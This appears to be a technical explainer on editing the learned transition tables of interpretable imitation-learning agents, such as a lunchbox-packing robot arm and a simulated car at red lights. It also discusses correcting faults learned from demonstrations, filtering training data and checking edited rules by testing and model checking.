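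## Editing the learned rules to change behaviour

Each entry of the transition table is a list of probabilities that adds up to 1, and an edit moves probability from one next state to another. If the lunchbox robot should pack a sandwich but never a burger, the operator finds the burger's entry in the initial state $S_0$ and moves the probability of 1 from $S_1$ to $S_0$, so that picking up a burger no longer counts as progress.

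The operator's procedure has five steps:

1. Read the table and work out what each state is for.
2. Find the entries behind the behaviour that should change.
3. Change them, keeping each sum at 1.
4. Run logical value iteration again with the new table.
5. Run the agent and count how often it carries out the new task.

The first step requires some interpretation, because the learned states have numbers instead of names. The operator has to infer from the entries for $S_1$ that the robot is holding food in that state, since the only way forward from there is to drop something into the lunchbox.

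The alternative to editing is to collect demonstrations of the new task and train again. Araki and colleagues report training times of 3.9 hours for the lunchbox and 33.2 hours for the cabinet.

### Ignoring, forbidding, requiring and reordering events

When an entry contains a single 1, logical value iteration assigns the same value to arriving where an event happens as to being there in the next automaton state. The basic edits follow from this.

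| Edit | Where the event leads | What arriving there is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | back to the same state | the same as at an empty cell |
| Forbid | the trap state | the trap's penalty |
| Require | the next stage, while every other way forward is closed | the value of the next stage |
| Reorder | different stages than before, in several states at once | depends on the new order |

Ignoring and forbidding an event can look the same in a test, because the robot stops fetching burgers in both cases. But if the burger lies on the shortest path to the sandwich, a robot that ignores burgers passes over it, while a robot that must avoid them goes around. The difference could matter on a real arm, because Araki and colleagues assume a pre-programmed routine that grasps an object when the hand is near it. If the routine ran every time the hand came close, the arm could pick up the burger that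 the planner was ignoring.

A ban also applies only in the state where the operator enters it. To keep the robot away from the burger throughout the task, the operator has to change the burger's entry in all four states before the goal.

No single table entry can mark an event as required. An event is required when the agent cannot reach the goal without it. In the learned lunchbox table, the sandwich and the burger both lead from $S_0$ to $S_1$, so ignoring the burger makes the sandwich required.

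### Three edits to the lunchbox

Outside the goal and trap states, the learned table has 24 entries, one for each combination of four states and six propositions. Araki and colleagues changed them as follows.

| New task | Changes in $S_0$ | Changes in $S_2$ | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the sandwich, then the banana | burger → $S_0$ | none | 1 |
| only the burger, then the banana | sandwich → $S_0$ | none | 1 |
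| banana, then sandwich or burger | banana → $S_1$; sandwich and burger → $S_0$ | sandwich and burger → $S_3$; banana → $S_2$ | 6 |

$S_1$ and $S_3$ stay the same in all three edits. In both states the robot has to put whatever it is holding into the lunchbox.

The third edit is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the operator makes the other five changes but forgets to change the sandwich entry in $S_0$. The robot can then start with either the banana or the sandwich, and it will choose whichever makes the whole route shorter. If it starts with the sandwich, it reaches $S_2$, where only a sandwich or burger leads to the goal state, so it packs one of those and finishes without a banana. On maps where starting with the banana gives a shorter route, the faulty table produces the right behaviour, so a few successful runs would not rule out the mistake.

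For the simulated tests of the first two edits, Araki and colleagues report only which food the robot chose, not whether it went on to pack the banana. For the third edit, they report how often the robot completed the whole task.

### Fetching the key before checking the lock

In the cabinet task, the robot first checks whether the cabinet is locked. If it is, the robot fetches the key, unlocks the cabinet and opens it. If not, it just opens the cabinet. An operator who already knows the cabinet is locked might want the robot to fetch the key first to save a trip.

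This edit changes five of the table's 40 entries, in three states. Araki and colleagues give a reason for each change.

| State | As learned | After the edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | checking the cabinet leads on | checking leads to the trap; fetching the key leads to $S_2$ | the robot must get the key first |
| $S_2$ | fetching the key leads on | checking the cabinet leads on instead | the robot now has the key and should check |
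| $S_4$ | unlocking the cabinet leads on | as before, but fetching the key leads to the trap | the robot should unlock, not go back for the key |

Their experiments used the complete edit. What an incomplete one would do follows from the task's rules and the purpose of each state:

- If the operator forgets the key's entry in $S_0$, the robot can't start. Checking the cabinet is forbidden, and under the original rule fetching the key early has no effect, so no route leads to the goal.
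- If the operator forgets to forbid checking in $S_0$, the robot can skip the key. Checking first and finding the cabinet locked leads to $S_2$, as in the original task, but the way forward from $S_2$ is now another check instead of the key. After that check, the robot goes on to unlock the cabinet without a key. The cabinet's cells lie close together on the grid, so this route is usually shorter than one that includes the key, and the planner would tend to choose it. A real arm would get stuck at the lock.
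- If the operator forgets $S_2$, the robot has the key but the table still requires it to fetch one. On the grid, it can step off the key's cell and back on, and then go and unlock the cabinet without checking it. The cabinet ends up open, so someone who counts only open cabinets would record a success.
- If the operator forgets $S_4$, perhaps nothing happens, since returning to the key has no effect under the original rule. The learned entry may be different, though. An expert who takes the shortest path never returns to the key at that stage, so the demonstrations provide little evidence about where the entry should lead.

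Only the first of these mistakes would be obvious from watching a few runs. To catch the second and third, the operator has to check the order of events as well as the outcome, and test on maps where the old order would be attractive.

### Trials on a robot arm

Araki and colleagues ran the original and edited policies on a Jaco arm, which has six joints and a three-fingered hand. They ran each task 20 times.

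| Task | Successes, 2019 | Successes, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lunchbox, as demonstrated | 18 | 20 |
| Lunchbox, only sandwich | 19 | 20 |
| Lunchbox, only burger | 18 | 19 |
| Lunchbox, banana first | 20 | 19 |
| Cabinet, as demonstrated | not run | 20 |
| Cabinet, key first | not run | 17 |
| Total | 75 of 80 | 115 of 120 |

In 2019, Araki and colleagues reported that the arm dropped the banana four times, and they attributed the fifth failure, in the burger task, to a bad path from the planner. Counting only the edited tasks, 57 of 60 trials succeeded. In 2020, they attributed all five failures to the arm, which dropped an object or lost its grip on the key.

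All five of the 2020 failures happened in edited tasks, which succeeded in 75 of 80 trials, while the original tasks succeeded in all 40. This is only weak evidence against the edits, because if editing made no difference, five failures spread at random over the 120 trials would all fall on edited tasks about 13% of the time. Three of the actual failures came from the edited cabinet task, in which the robot has to check the cabinet after fetching the key. That may give it more chances to lose its grip.

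The trials show that an arm can carry out the edited plans, but they are not a hard test of the planning. In simulation, the 2019 planner failed in about 17% of runs of the original lunchbox task. At that rate, 20 trials would include three or four planning failures, but the trials with the arm had none. The layouts on the real table may have been easier than the random ones in simulation.

Araki and colleagues also made all the edits themselves. They had written the original task formulas, so they knew what each table should contain, and the tables they edited were small. They report no edits to the dungeon table from the 2020 method, which has 99 entries, covering nine states before the goal and 11 propositions.

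### Adding a state

With the 2019 method, an operator editing the table can use only the states and propositions it already has. The driving table covers red and green lights, the left lane, obstacles and the destination, so no change to its entries can make the car give way to a school bus.

A missing state is the easier problem to fix, at least in principle. Packing a sandwich, then a burger, then a banana requires two states, $N_1$ and $N_2$, that the lunchbox table does not have.

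| State | Way forward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | sandwich | $S_1$ |
| $S_1$ | lunchbox | $N_1$ (previously $S_2$) |
| $N_1$ | burger | $N_2$ |
| $N_2$ | lunchbox | $S_2$ |
| $S_2$ | banana | $S_3$ |
| $S_3$ | lunchbox | Goal |

The operator changes two existing entries, the burger in $S_0$ and the lunchbox in $S_1$, and writes 12 new ones. The new states contain nothing the agent learned from the demonstrations, so the operator has to make obstacles lead to the trap state in both of them. Otherwise the robot will be free to run into obstacles while it deals with the burger.

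Each new state also needs a reward. In the 2020 method, the reward depends only on the automaton state and the designer supplies the movements, so one number per state is enough. The planner can then run on the larger table. The 2019 network learns a separate reward map for each state. No demonstration has trained a map for $N_1$, so the operator would have to copy one from another state, along with anything the network had stored in it. All the edits Araki and colleagues tested use only existing states.

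### Adding a proposition

A new proposition needs an entry in every state and a way for the agent to tell where it is true, which for school buses means a detector. Araki and colleagues argue that this is feasible because engineers can train an image-recognition network separately from the driving task, and on much more data. Nobody recorded where the buses were in the demonstrations, so the operator has to fill in the new entries by deciding what a bus means in each state.

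The 2020 method also assumes that exactly one proposition is true in each cell. If a school bus can stop at a red light, the designer needs a third proposition for "bus at a red light", with its own entries. Some rules also need new actions. The car in this domain can only move to a neighbouring cell or wait, so "drive slowly past schools" would have no effect even with a perfect school detector.

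The Logical Options Framework makes some of these additions easier because it keeps the movement skills separate from the automaton. Araki and colleagues distinguish between subgoals, such as reaching the grocery store, safety propositions, such as driving into a lake, and events outside the agent's control, such as a phone call. How much work an addition takes depends on which of the three types it is.

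| Addition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| a new stage made of known subgoals | a new automaton and new planning |
| an event outside the agent's control | a way to detect it, a new automaton and new planning |
| a subgoal | the same, plus training one new skill |
| something to avoid | a way to detect it, plus retraining the skills whose routes it might affect |

The last row follows from how the agent learns its skills. The training reward includes penalties for unsafe places, so a skill the agent learned before anyone marked the lake as unsafe may lead straight through it. Adding a prohibition can therefore require more retraining than adding a destination.

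### Changing the goals of an imitative model

Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, redirect a learned driving policy without an automaton. They train a neural network on 25 hours of simulated driving to estimate how likely an expert would be to take any given path over the next four seconds. The operator then supplies a goal at run time, and the planner looks for the path $\tau$ that maximises

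$$\log q(\tau\mid x)+\log p(G\mid \tau,x)$$

where $x$ is what the car senses, $q$ is the learned probability that an expert would take the path, and $p(G\mid\tau,x)$ measures how well the path meets the goal $G$. The goal can be a point, a line, a region or a map of costs. Changing it requires no retraining.

This lets the operator add hazards that nobody named during training. Rhinehart and colleagues placed simulated potholes on the road and gave the planner a map of them. In the town where the model was trained, the car hit 10 of 230 potholes, compared with 177 without the map. It avoided them partly by driving closer to the centre line, and its time in the wrong lane rose from 0% to 1.53%. In a second town, it hit 35 of 154 potholes and reached its destination in 70% of episodes instead of 100%. Each of these figures comes from only ten episodes.

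The goals can also depend on traffic lights. When the operator described the route as a series of regions, the car's rate of red-light violations in the first town was 56%. The rate fell to 2.8% after Rhinehart and colleagues made the choice of goals depend on the light's state.

The learned model gives low probability to paths that an expert would not take, which can outweigh a goal that requires such a path. Suppose a goal lies 3 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane, and a path that ends there has a log-probability 8 lower than a path that stays in the correct lane. With a Gaussian goal of variance $\varepsilon$, staying in the lane misses the goal by 3 metres and lowers the score by $3^2/(2\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon=1$, this penalty is 4.5, which is less than 8, so the car stays in its lane. If $\varepsilon=0.25$, the penalty is 18 and the car crosses over.

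Rhinehart and colleagues used this resistance to protect the car from bad directions. They placed all the goals on the wrong side of the road and increased $\varepsilon$. In the first town, the car still reached every destination and spent 0.34% of its time in the wrong lane. But the same resistance would hinder an operator who had a good reason to send the car into the other lane, such as to avoid roadworks.

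Araki and colleagues consider this approach less precise than editing an automaton, because the operator has to assign probability distributions to goals or adjust "arbitrary costs". The pothole results partly support this view. An operator who sets a cost for potholes cannot tell from that cost how much wrong-lane driving it will cause, because the effect depends on how the cost compares with probabilities inside a neural network. In 2021, Araki and colleagues acknowledged that the method has "a degree of manipulability" but objected that the policy has to be optimised again after each change. This objection is weaker, since their own planner also has to recompute its values after an edit.

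The two methods suit different problems, and none of these papers compares them on the same task. Rhinehart and colleagues' model works in continuous space with laser-scanner data, and it can accept a new hazard as a cost map. It has no automaton state to record which steps of a task are complete, so a separate route planner has to supply the goals in the right order. The red-light rule is also outside the learned model, in the code that chooses the goals. The rule doesn't change what the network learned about red lights, so the car would return to its old rate of violations if someone switched back to the simpler goals.

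## Correcting an agent trained on faulty demonstrations

An imitator copies its expert's faults about as often as the expert commits them. The operator often knows which rule the expert broke, such as a traffic law. If the agent stores that rule as an entry in a table, the operator can correct the entry without collecting new data. Araki and colleagues have made this argument since 2018, because most imitation learning methods assume experts make no mistakes.

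Even a low fault rate matters when an agent meets the same situation many times. If a car runs each red light with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that it runs at least one of the next 20 is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

Halving the rate to 5% lowers this only to 64%. To keep it below 1%, the car could run no more than about one light in 2,000.

Training on pooled recordings can also spread a fault. Suppose one driver in ten runs every red light and the other nine always stop. A passenger with a randomly chosen driver has a 10% chance of seeing a violation over 20 red lights. An agent that can't tell the drivers apart learns to run each red light with 10% probability, so its passenger has an 88% chance of seeing at least one violation over the same 20 lights.

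### The red-light experiment

Araki and colleagues tested the argument in their simulated driving domain, using a table with a separate state for waiting at a red light. In the faulty version, the car has only a 90% chance of entering that state at a red light. Otherwise, it stays in its normal driving state and drives on as if there were no light. The edit raises the chance of entering the waiting state to 100%.

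| At a red light, from normal driving | Faulty table | Edited table |
|---|---|---|
| probability of staying in normal driving | 0.1 | 0 |
| probability of moving to the waiting state | 0.9 | 1 |
| red lights run, over 1,000 runs | 9.88% | 0% |

The unedited agent ran red lights at almost exactly the rate in its table, which suggests that it chose its next automaton state at random, using the table's probabilities. If it had always moved to the most probable state, it would have entered the waiting state at every red light, even with the faulty table. That simpler change could have removed this particular fault too.

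It is also doubtful that the agent learned the faulty table. Araki and colleagues write "We model this scenario" in the text of the 2021 paper, but in the caption they write that the network "has learned" the table. They describe no demonstrations in which a driver runs a red light, and their simulated experts always stopped because they followed the intended automaton. Araki and colleagues most likely set the entries to 0.1 and 0.9 by hand.

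They probably ran the experiment only once. Their 2018 poster reports the same result, as 90.12% and 100% of lights obeyed, and the numbers in the 2019 and 2021 papers are identical even though the learning method changed in between. Given faultless demonstrations, the later method learned a different driving table, in which the car must pass a green light before it can finish.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that editing the table removes a fault in it, but no evidence that learning from bad drivers puts the fault there.

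### Where the fault would be stored

With the 2019 method, the fault might not appear in the table. In the experiments, the stage labels came from the intended automaton, which enters the waiting state whenever the car arrives at a red light, whether or not the driver stops. If the drivers ran 10 of 100 red lights, all 100 arrivals would still be labeled "waiting at a red light". The learned probability in the table would be 1, and only the recorded actions would contain the violations.

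If most drivers ran the lights, Araki and colleagues' 2019 network could reproduce their actions by learning rewards that make it best to drive on in the waiting state. The table would then contain the correct rule, but the car would break it, and the operator would have no wrong entry to change. An entry of 0.1 would appear in the table only if someone labeled one approach in ten as normal driving, based on what the driver did.

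The later method suits the problem better because it has no labels and can't store a bonus for one particular junction in its rewards. Its model of the expert also fits a driver who treats one red light in ten like an empty road. If the hidden states were visible, adding 90 stops and 10 violations to starting values of 0.5 for each of the five states would give an estimated probability of ignoring the light of 10.5/102.5, or 0.102, so the operator would see the fault at about its true rate. But the states are hidden, and Araki and colleagues report no test of whether the method recovers this probability from faulty recordings.

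*Explainable machine learning for task planning in robotics* (Leech, 2019), a master's thesis by one of Araki's co-authors, also applies the 2019 network, to a robot that searches cabinets for a possible explosive device. The thesis demonstrates "error correction in the robot's behavior", which is closer to the edits to the lunchbox and cabinet tables than to a test with a faulty expert.

### Occasional and systematic faults

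An agent that always takes the most likely action avoids occasional faults, which are rare among similar situations, but not systematic ones. A systematic fault is one that drivers usually commit in some recognisable situation, such as at an empty junction at night, and the agent commits it every time that situation arises.

Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 approaches to red lights, and the agent can tell day from night.

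| Red lights run | Day (900 approaches) | Night (100 approaches) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| by the drivers | 18 | 70 | 88 |
| by an agent that copies their rates | 18 | 70 | 88 |
| by an agent that takes the likeliest action | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| after an edit for both day and night | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the most likely action prevents all 18 daytime violations but adds 30 at night, so the agent runs more red lights in total than the drivers did.

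The same thing happens when an agent chooses a whole plan by its probability. In *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints* (2021), Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues learned an automaton whose probabilities reflect how often the demonstrators chose each sequence of events. They then planned the most probable sequence that the robot could carry out. They gave a robot arm nine demonstrations of building an arch. Five were fast, three took 1.4 times as many actions as the fast ones, and a very bad one took three times as many. The arm learned the fast way, but the same method would have favoured a slow way if most of the demonstrations had been slow.

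An edit can remove both kinds of fault, but the operator has to recognise them. If the table has one proposition for all red lights, it combines the day and night violations into a single entry of 0.088, which looks like occasional carelessness. Setting that entry to 0 corrects both, but an operator who tolerates small rates might leave it alone and never learn that the drivers ran most red lights at night.

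A fault that every driver commits is harder to spot. If nobody in the recordings stops at stop signs, the table has a probability of 1 for driving on, just as it does for an empty stretch of road. The operator can't tell from the number that it is wrong and has to know the rule from elsewhere. The table may also lack a state for having to stop, since no driver behaved as if there were one. The operator would then have to add that state before correcting the fault.

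Some apparent faults are justified. Of ten drivers who ran a red light, one might have done so because a police officer waved them through. If the table has no proposition for the officer, setting the entry to 0 removes the exception along with the faults.

### A corrected light and a different route

Correcting one entry can change what the agent does elsewhere, because the planner uses the entry to value every route that passes the light. Suppose that, on arriving at a red light, ignoring it is worth 10 and stopping is worth 7. With the faulty table, arriving there is worth

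$$0.1\times 10+0.9\times 7=7.3$$

After the edit, the road with the light is worth 7.0. If a detour is worth 7.1, the edit makes the car switch from that road to the detour, so it doesn't reach the light where the operator wanted it to stop.

The planner correctly chooses the detour, which is better under the corrected rule. Before the edit, a 10% chance of not having to wait made the road look better than it is for a law-abiding car. But the detour might lead past a school, and the operator could not have predicted the change of route from the edited entry alone.

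The size of the effect depends on how bad the fault was. The road's value falls by the probability of ignoring the light times the advantage of doing so. Here that is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which takes the road from 7.3 to 7.0, so only detours worth between those two values become better than the road. If the drivers had ignored half the lights, the road would have fallen from 8.5 to 7.0, and many more detours would have become better.

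The learned rewards make the new choice even less certain. The drivers' preference for the road shows only that the detour was worth less than 7.3 to them. They would have driven the same way whether it was worth 7.1 or 6.9, so their demonstrations provide little information about which value is right, but the car's route after the edit depends on the difference.

If the car avoids the light, a count of violations would be perfect even if the new rule had a mistake in it. Araki and colleagues report only the share of red lights run, not the routes. A test of the correction has to start the car where it can't avoid a red light. Checking whether the edit makes the car avoid the light requires comparing its routes before and after the edit.

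### Removing the faulty recordings

If the operator has the original recordings, they can remove the bad ones and retrain the agent. This also works for a neural network with no readable rules. The difficulty is finding the bad recordings and having enough good ones left to train on.

Discarding whole recordings can remove most of the data. If drivers run 10% of lights and each recording includes 20 lights, 88% of the recordings contain at least one violation, and removing them leaves 12% of the data. Cutting out only the violations keeps much more, but then someone has to locate each one.

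Giving bad examples less weight reduces the fault but doesn't remove it. Suppose the demonstrations contain 10 violations in 100 approaches, and each violation counts a tenth as much as a stop. The learned violation rate falls from 10% to 1/91, or 1.1%, which still means a 20% chance of at least one violation in 20 lights.

Robotics researchers have proposed automatic scores to find bad recordings. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks recordings by a quality score, discards a chosen fraction of the worst, and compares its score with measures such as jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and path length. A smoothness score would be a poor test of whether drivers obey red lights. A car that drives straight through moves more smoothly than one that brakes and pulls away again, so filtering by smoothness could remove the drivers who stopped.

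A similar reversal occurred in Bedi's (2026) *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, which compared seven scores in a simple simulated task where a robot arm had to grasp an object and carry it to a goal. Bedi deliberately damaged 40% of the recordings, but the scores were computed without information about which ones. In one condition, the defects were subtle, such as shaky movements and recordings cut short. In the other, the arm opened its gripper on the way to the goal and dropped the object. For each score, Bedi then trained a policy on 150 of the recordings it kept and measured how often the policy succeeded.

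| Training recordings | Success, subtle defects | Success, dropped object |
|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| filtered by smoothness | 70.0% | 27.3% |
| best filter in that condition | 71.3% | 48.0% |
| clean recordings only | 72.0% | 62.7% |

The best filter for subtle defects looked for unusual statistics in the actions, and it recovered almost all of the loss. For dropped objects, it did no better than no filter, and the best filter instead compared the path of each recording with its nearest neighbours. Bedi describes this as recovering a third of the loss, though the figures in the table give 45%.

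The errors in shaky movements go in different directions, so they largely cancel out when a policy averages over many recordings. Opening the gripper on the way is the same error at the same stage each time, so averaging does not remove it. The recordings with drops even tended to get higher smoothness scores than the clean ones.

Finding the bad recordings was also not enough to repair the policy. Bedi measured detection by the chance that a filter scores a random clean recording above a random defective one. For dropped objects, this chance was 0.86 for the nearest-neighbour filter and 0.76 for a filter that compared each path with the average behaviour in the data. The policy trained on the second filter's selection succeeded in only 37.3% of runs, barely more than without filtering. Both filters remove some good recordings by mistake, and which ones they remove also affects the policy.

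These success rates are rough estimates. Bedi used three random seeds with 50 test runs each, and policies trained only on clean recordings had success rates that differed by nine percentage points between the two conditions, on the same task. The drop in success with the smoothness filter is within the variation between seeds. Bedi also chose the two types of damage so that one would show up in the actions and the other only in the path. The experiment is therefore better evidence that filters can miss an important fault than of how often they do.

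*CUPID* (2025) addresses the gap between detection and repair by judging each recording by its effect on the finished policy. The method runs the trained policy in the world and uses the results to estimate which recordings to remove. The paper also reports that intuitive quality measures sometimes select worse data than random choice. The operator doesn't have to name the fault, but the robot has to run the faulty policy to provide the data. That may be acceptable for a robot arm that drops blocks, but less so for a car that runs red lights. If the measure of success ignores red lights, the method would also have no basis for removing recordings of violations, which may even shorten the trip.

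An operator who can name the fault can filter the training data without a general quality score, for example by using a program to delete every moment when the car passed a red light. Such filtering requires the same knowledge as an edit: the rule and a way to detect red lights. The edit is quicker, since the agent only has to plan again, and it works even if the recordings are no longer available. It can also correct a fault that every driver commits, where filtering would leave no examples of the right behaviour. But filtering can remove faults from rewards and movements that no table entry controls.

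### Inferring, practising and asking

Other methods try to train an agent that outperforms the expert, or ask people for more information. Araki and colleagues mention two such methods as alternatives to editing. In 2015, MacGlashan and Littman combined imitation with inferring the expert's intention, and in 2018, Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to correct policies learned from imperfect demonstrations.

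To infer an intention, a learner looks for the goals that best explain the expert's choices and treats some deviations from those goals as mistakes. In a common model, the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its value. Under this model, a driver who runs 10% of red lights values stopping more than running by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and an agent that pursues the same goals without mistakes always stops. If the driver runs 70% of red lights, the inferred value of running is about 0.8 higher than that of stopping, and the agent always runs them. Inferring intentions this way removes occasional faults but preserves systematic ones, much like taking the most likely action. Araki and colleagues note that MacGlashan and Littman's method also requires knowing how actions change the world.

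Reinforcement learning can remove a systematic fault, because the agent practises and receives rewards that do not depend on what the expert did. The operator still has to know the rule in order to provide a reward that penalises the fault. The agent also needs somewhere safe to practise. If the penalty is too small compared with the time saved, the agent will learn to run red lights because doing so earns more reward.

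In DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, the agent acts, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the agent trains again on the enlarged data. The main purpose is to teach the agent to recover from situations that never occur in the original demonstrations. DAgger can also help with faults in the demonstrations if the expert's answers are better than the expert's actions. For example, a driver who runs a red light through inattention will probably say "stop" when asked, but a driver who believes that nobody has to stop at night will repeat the fault in the answers.

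People can also correct an automaton without reading it. Gutierrez, Chu and colleagues let a user show the robot what it should have done. Their algorithm converts the robot's automaton into a probabilistic model and considers three types of structural change. It uses approximate Bayesian model selection to choose the change that best accounts for the correction, or to leave the automaton alone. They tested the choice of changes in a simulated block-sorting task and the full algorithm on a real robot. The user doesn't need to understand states and transitions but has to perform the task correctly. The user also relies on the algorithm to choose the right change, whereas an operator who edits the table chooses it directly.

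### Automatic repair

Ghosh and colleagues use a program to make the correction. The designer states a requirement formally, and the program searches for a small change that makes the trained system meet it. The program can change the model's probabilities, the training data or the reward.

Suppose the requirement is that the car has at most a 1% chance of running any of 20 red lights. The three kinds of repair would then work as follows:

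- To repair the model, the program lowers the faulty entry from 0.1 to about 0.0005 and stops there, because that is the smallest change that meets the requirement. An operator would set it to 0.
- To repair the data, it has to remove all 10 violations from the 100 recorded approaches. Even one violation among 91 approaches would leave a rate of 1.1%.
- To repair the reward, it penalises running a light until stopping is worth more. If ignoring the light is worth 10 and stopping 7, a penalty of more than 3 is enough for an agent that takes the best action.

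Nobody has to find the faulty entry, which helps when a model has thousands of entries. But the program repairs only what the requirement covers, and it may meet the requirement in a way the designer did not intend. For instance, a repaired reward might keep the car from running red lights by making it avoid every road with a traffic light.

The approaches differ in what someone has to supply and in which faults can survive.

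| Approach | What it needs | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| editing the table | the rule, and an entry that controls it | faults in rewards and movements |
| filtering or weighting recordings | a way to find the fault, and enough good recordings | faults that the filter misses or everyone commits |
| inferring the intention | a model of how experts make mistakes | systematic faults |
| reinforcement learning | a reward and safe practice | faults that the reward does not penalise |
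| asking the expert during training | an expert who answers correctly | faults that the expert believes are right |
| automatic repair | a formal requirement and a model to check | faults that the requirement leaves out |

### Safety rules during and after learning

An edit adds a rule to an agent that has already been trained. If the designer knows the rule before training, the agent can follow it from the start. Watanabe and colleagues compared these two approaches using a robot that has to reach a charging station on a grid. The robot must avoid lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off, for instance on a carpet, before it charges.

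The learner starts with a tree of all the recorded event sequences, then merges similar branches to produce a small automaton. With only five demonstrations and a setting that merges eagerly, it produced a two-state automaton. This automaton required the robot to reach a charging station but no longer required it to dry off, because the learner had merged branches where the robot was wet with branches where it was dry.

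Watanabe and colleagues then added the safety rule in two ways. In the first, they removed every unsafe transition after learning had finished and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the second, they recorded what the safety rule required at each branch during learning, and let the learner merge two branches only if these requirements matched. Both automata ruled out unsafe behaviour, but the second captured the demonstrators' preferences much better. The average error in its probabilities was 0.0000742, compared with 0.00165 for the first. The second automaton also had only five states, compared with 13. In a larger comparison with more demonstrations, imposing the rule during learning again gave the lowest error, and adding it afterwards was still better than leaving it out.

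A small example shows where the extra error comes from. Suppose dry robots go to the charger 18 times and to the carpet 12 times, and wet robots go to the carpet all 10 times. A learner that mixes the two groups counts 18 trips to the charger out of 40, or 45%. Removing the unsafe option afterwards corrects the policy for wet robots, which now always go to the carpet. But the learner still estimates that dry robots go to the charger 45% of the time, when the correct figure is 60%. If the safety rule separates the two groups from the start, the learner estimates the rates for both correctly.

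An operator who edits a learned table may face the same problem. The edit can forbid the unsafe event but leave mistakes in other entries that the learner made because it didn't know the rule. The numbers do not apply directly, because Araki and colleagues' planner uses rewards rather than the probabilities of different sequences to represent what the expert wants. If the rule was known in advance, it is still worth retraining with the rule in place and comparing the result with the edited agent.

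Watanabe and colleagues' proof for the better method assumes that no demonstration breaks the safety rule. If some drivers ran red lights, someone would first have to remove or trim those recordings. The experiments also used only safe demonstrations, so they do not establish which order works better when demonstrations are faulty.

The 2020 method of Araki and colleagues can take a known rule as a prior, but faulty data can partly override it. In the earlier example of 90 stops and 10 violations, a designer could add a prior equivalent to 1,000 more stops. The estimated probability of ignoring a red light would fall to 10.5/1102.5, or just under 1%, but the chance of at least one violation in 20 lights would still be 17%. To rule out violations in the table, the designer has to fix the entry for ignoring a red light at 0 during training, or the operator has to set it to 0 afterwards.

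## What a corrected rule guarantees about behaviour

After the edit to the red-light entry, the simulated car ran no red lights in 1,000 runs. But the simulation told the agent exactly where the red lights were, which no camera can do on a real road. The edited entry only decides what happens after the car has detected a red light. For the car to stop, four things have to go right:

1. The sensors detect that the car is at a red light.
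2. The agent enters the waiting state and stays there until the light turns green.
3. The planner completes its calculation, and its rewards make waiting better than driving on.
4. The car carries out the movement that the planner chose.

Suppose each of these four works at 99% of red lights, independently of the others, and the car runs the light if any of them fails. The car then obeys 96% of red lights and has a 55% chance of running at least one of 20.

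### Missed red lights

Suppose the detector misses 2% of red lights and the car runs every light it misses. With the faulty table, the car also ignores a tenth of the lights it detects, so its violation rate is

$$0.02+0.98\times 0.1=0.118$$

The edit lowers the chance of a violation at each light from 11.8% to 2%. Over 20 lights, the chance of at least one violation falls from 92% to 33%. The operator has already set the entry for ignoring a red light to 0, so any further improvement has to come from the detector.

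These figures hold only if misses are independent. If a tree hides one light, the car will run that light whenever it is red, and a citywide average will not show this. An engineer can make the detector report a red light on weaker evidence, but then the car will stop at more green lights.

### Losing track of the stage

The agent updates its automaton state from what it detects, so a momentary error can have lasting effects. If a car waits at a red light for 100 time steps, and the detector has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting green at each step, the chance of at least one false report is about 10%. One false report is enough to let the car drive on. Requiring several green reports in a row would make this much less likely.

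The lunchbox robot can also lose track of what it is holding. Araki and colleagues treat "the robot has grasped the banana" as true once the hand is at the banana's location. If the banana then slips out of the hand, no proposition records the loss. The robot continues to the lunchbox, opens its empty hand and enters the goal state with no banana in the lunchbox, even though the table is correct.

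### When the trap is the better option

The trap state is a penalty, not a wall. The agent will enter it if the alternatives are worth even less. Suppose every step before the goal has a reward of −1, every step in the trap −0.5 and every step in the goal state 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. The trap is worth $-0.5/(1-0.9)=-5$, and stepping into it from a neighbouring cell is worth

$$-1+0.9\times(-5)=-5.5$$

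Reaching the goal in seven steps has a value of −5.2, and reaching it in eight has a value of −5.7. The agent therefore obeys the rule when the goal is at most seven steps away and breaks it when the goal is further. A positive reward for the goal would increase this distance but not remove the limit. The problem disappears if the penalty for a step in the trap is at least as large as the penalty for an ordinary step, because every route to the goal is then better than the trap.

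An operator who forbids an event should therefore check the rewards as well as the table. This is easy in the 2020 method, which has only one reward per automaton state.

The planner also needs enough sweeps for value to spread from the goal back to the agent. An edit that adds a stage makes the route longer, so the number of sweeps that worked for the original task may be too few.

### How much a clean test proves

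If an agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 trials, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. If 1,000 trials produce no violations, the violation rate is therefore at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound is $3/n$.

A car that runs 0.3% of red lights still has a 6% chance of running at least one of the next 20. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a rate of one in 2,000, and confirming that rate takes about 6,000 trials without a violation. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so a thousand simulated runs with perfect detection provide no evidence of how the car behaves in fog.

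Model checking can rule out violations completely, but only in a model. A program explores every situation that the model allows, instead of a sample. To check an edited table, an engineer writes the requirement as a second automaton and runs the two side by side:

1. Start with the initial state of both automata.
2. Add every pair of states that one more event can lead to.
3. Repeat until no new pairs appear.
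4. Look for a pair that breaks the requirement. If there is one, the events leading to it form a counterexample.

Take the banana-first edit in which the operator forgot to change the sandwich entry in $S_0$. The requirement is that the robot never reaches the goal state without having picked up a banana, so the second automaton only has to remember whether it has. The search finds this sequence:

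| Event | Table state | Banana picked up? |
|---|---|---|
| start | $S_0$ | no |
| sandwich | $S_1$ | no |
| lunchbox | $S_2$ | no |
| sandwich | $S_3$ | no |
| lunchbox | Goal | no |

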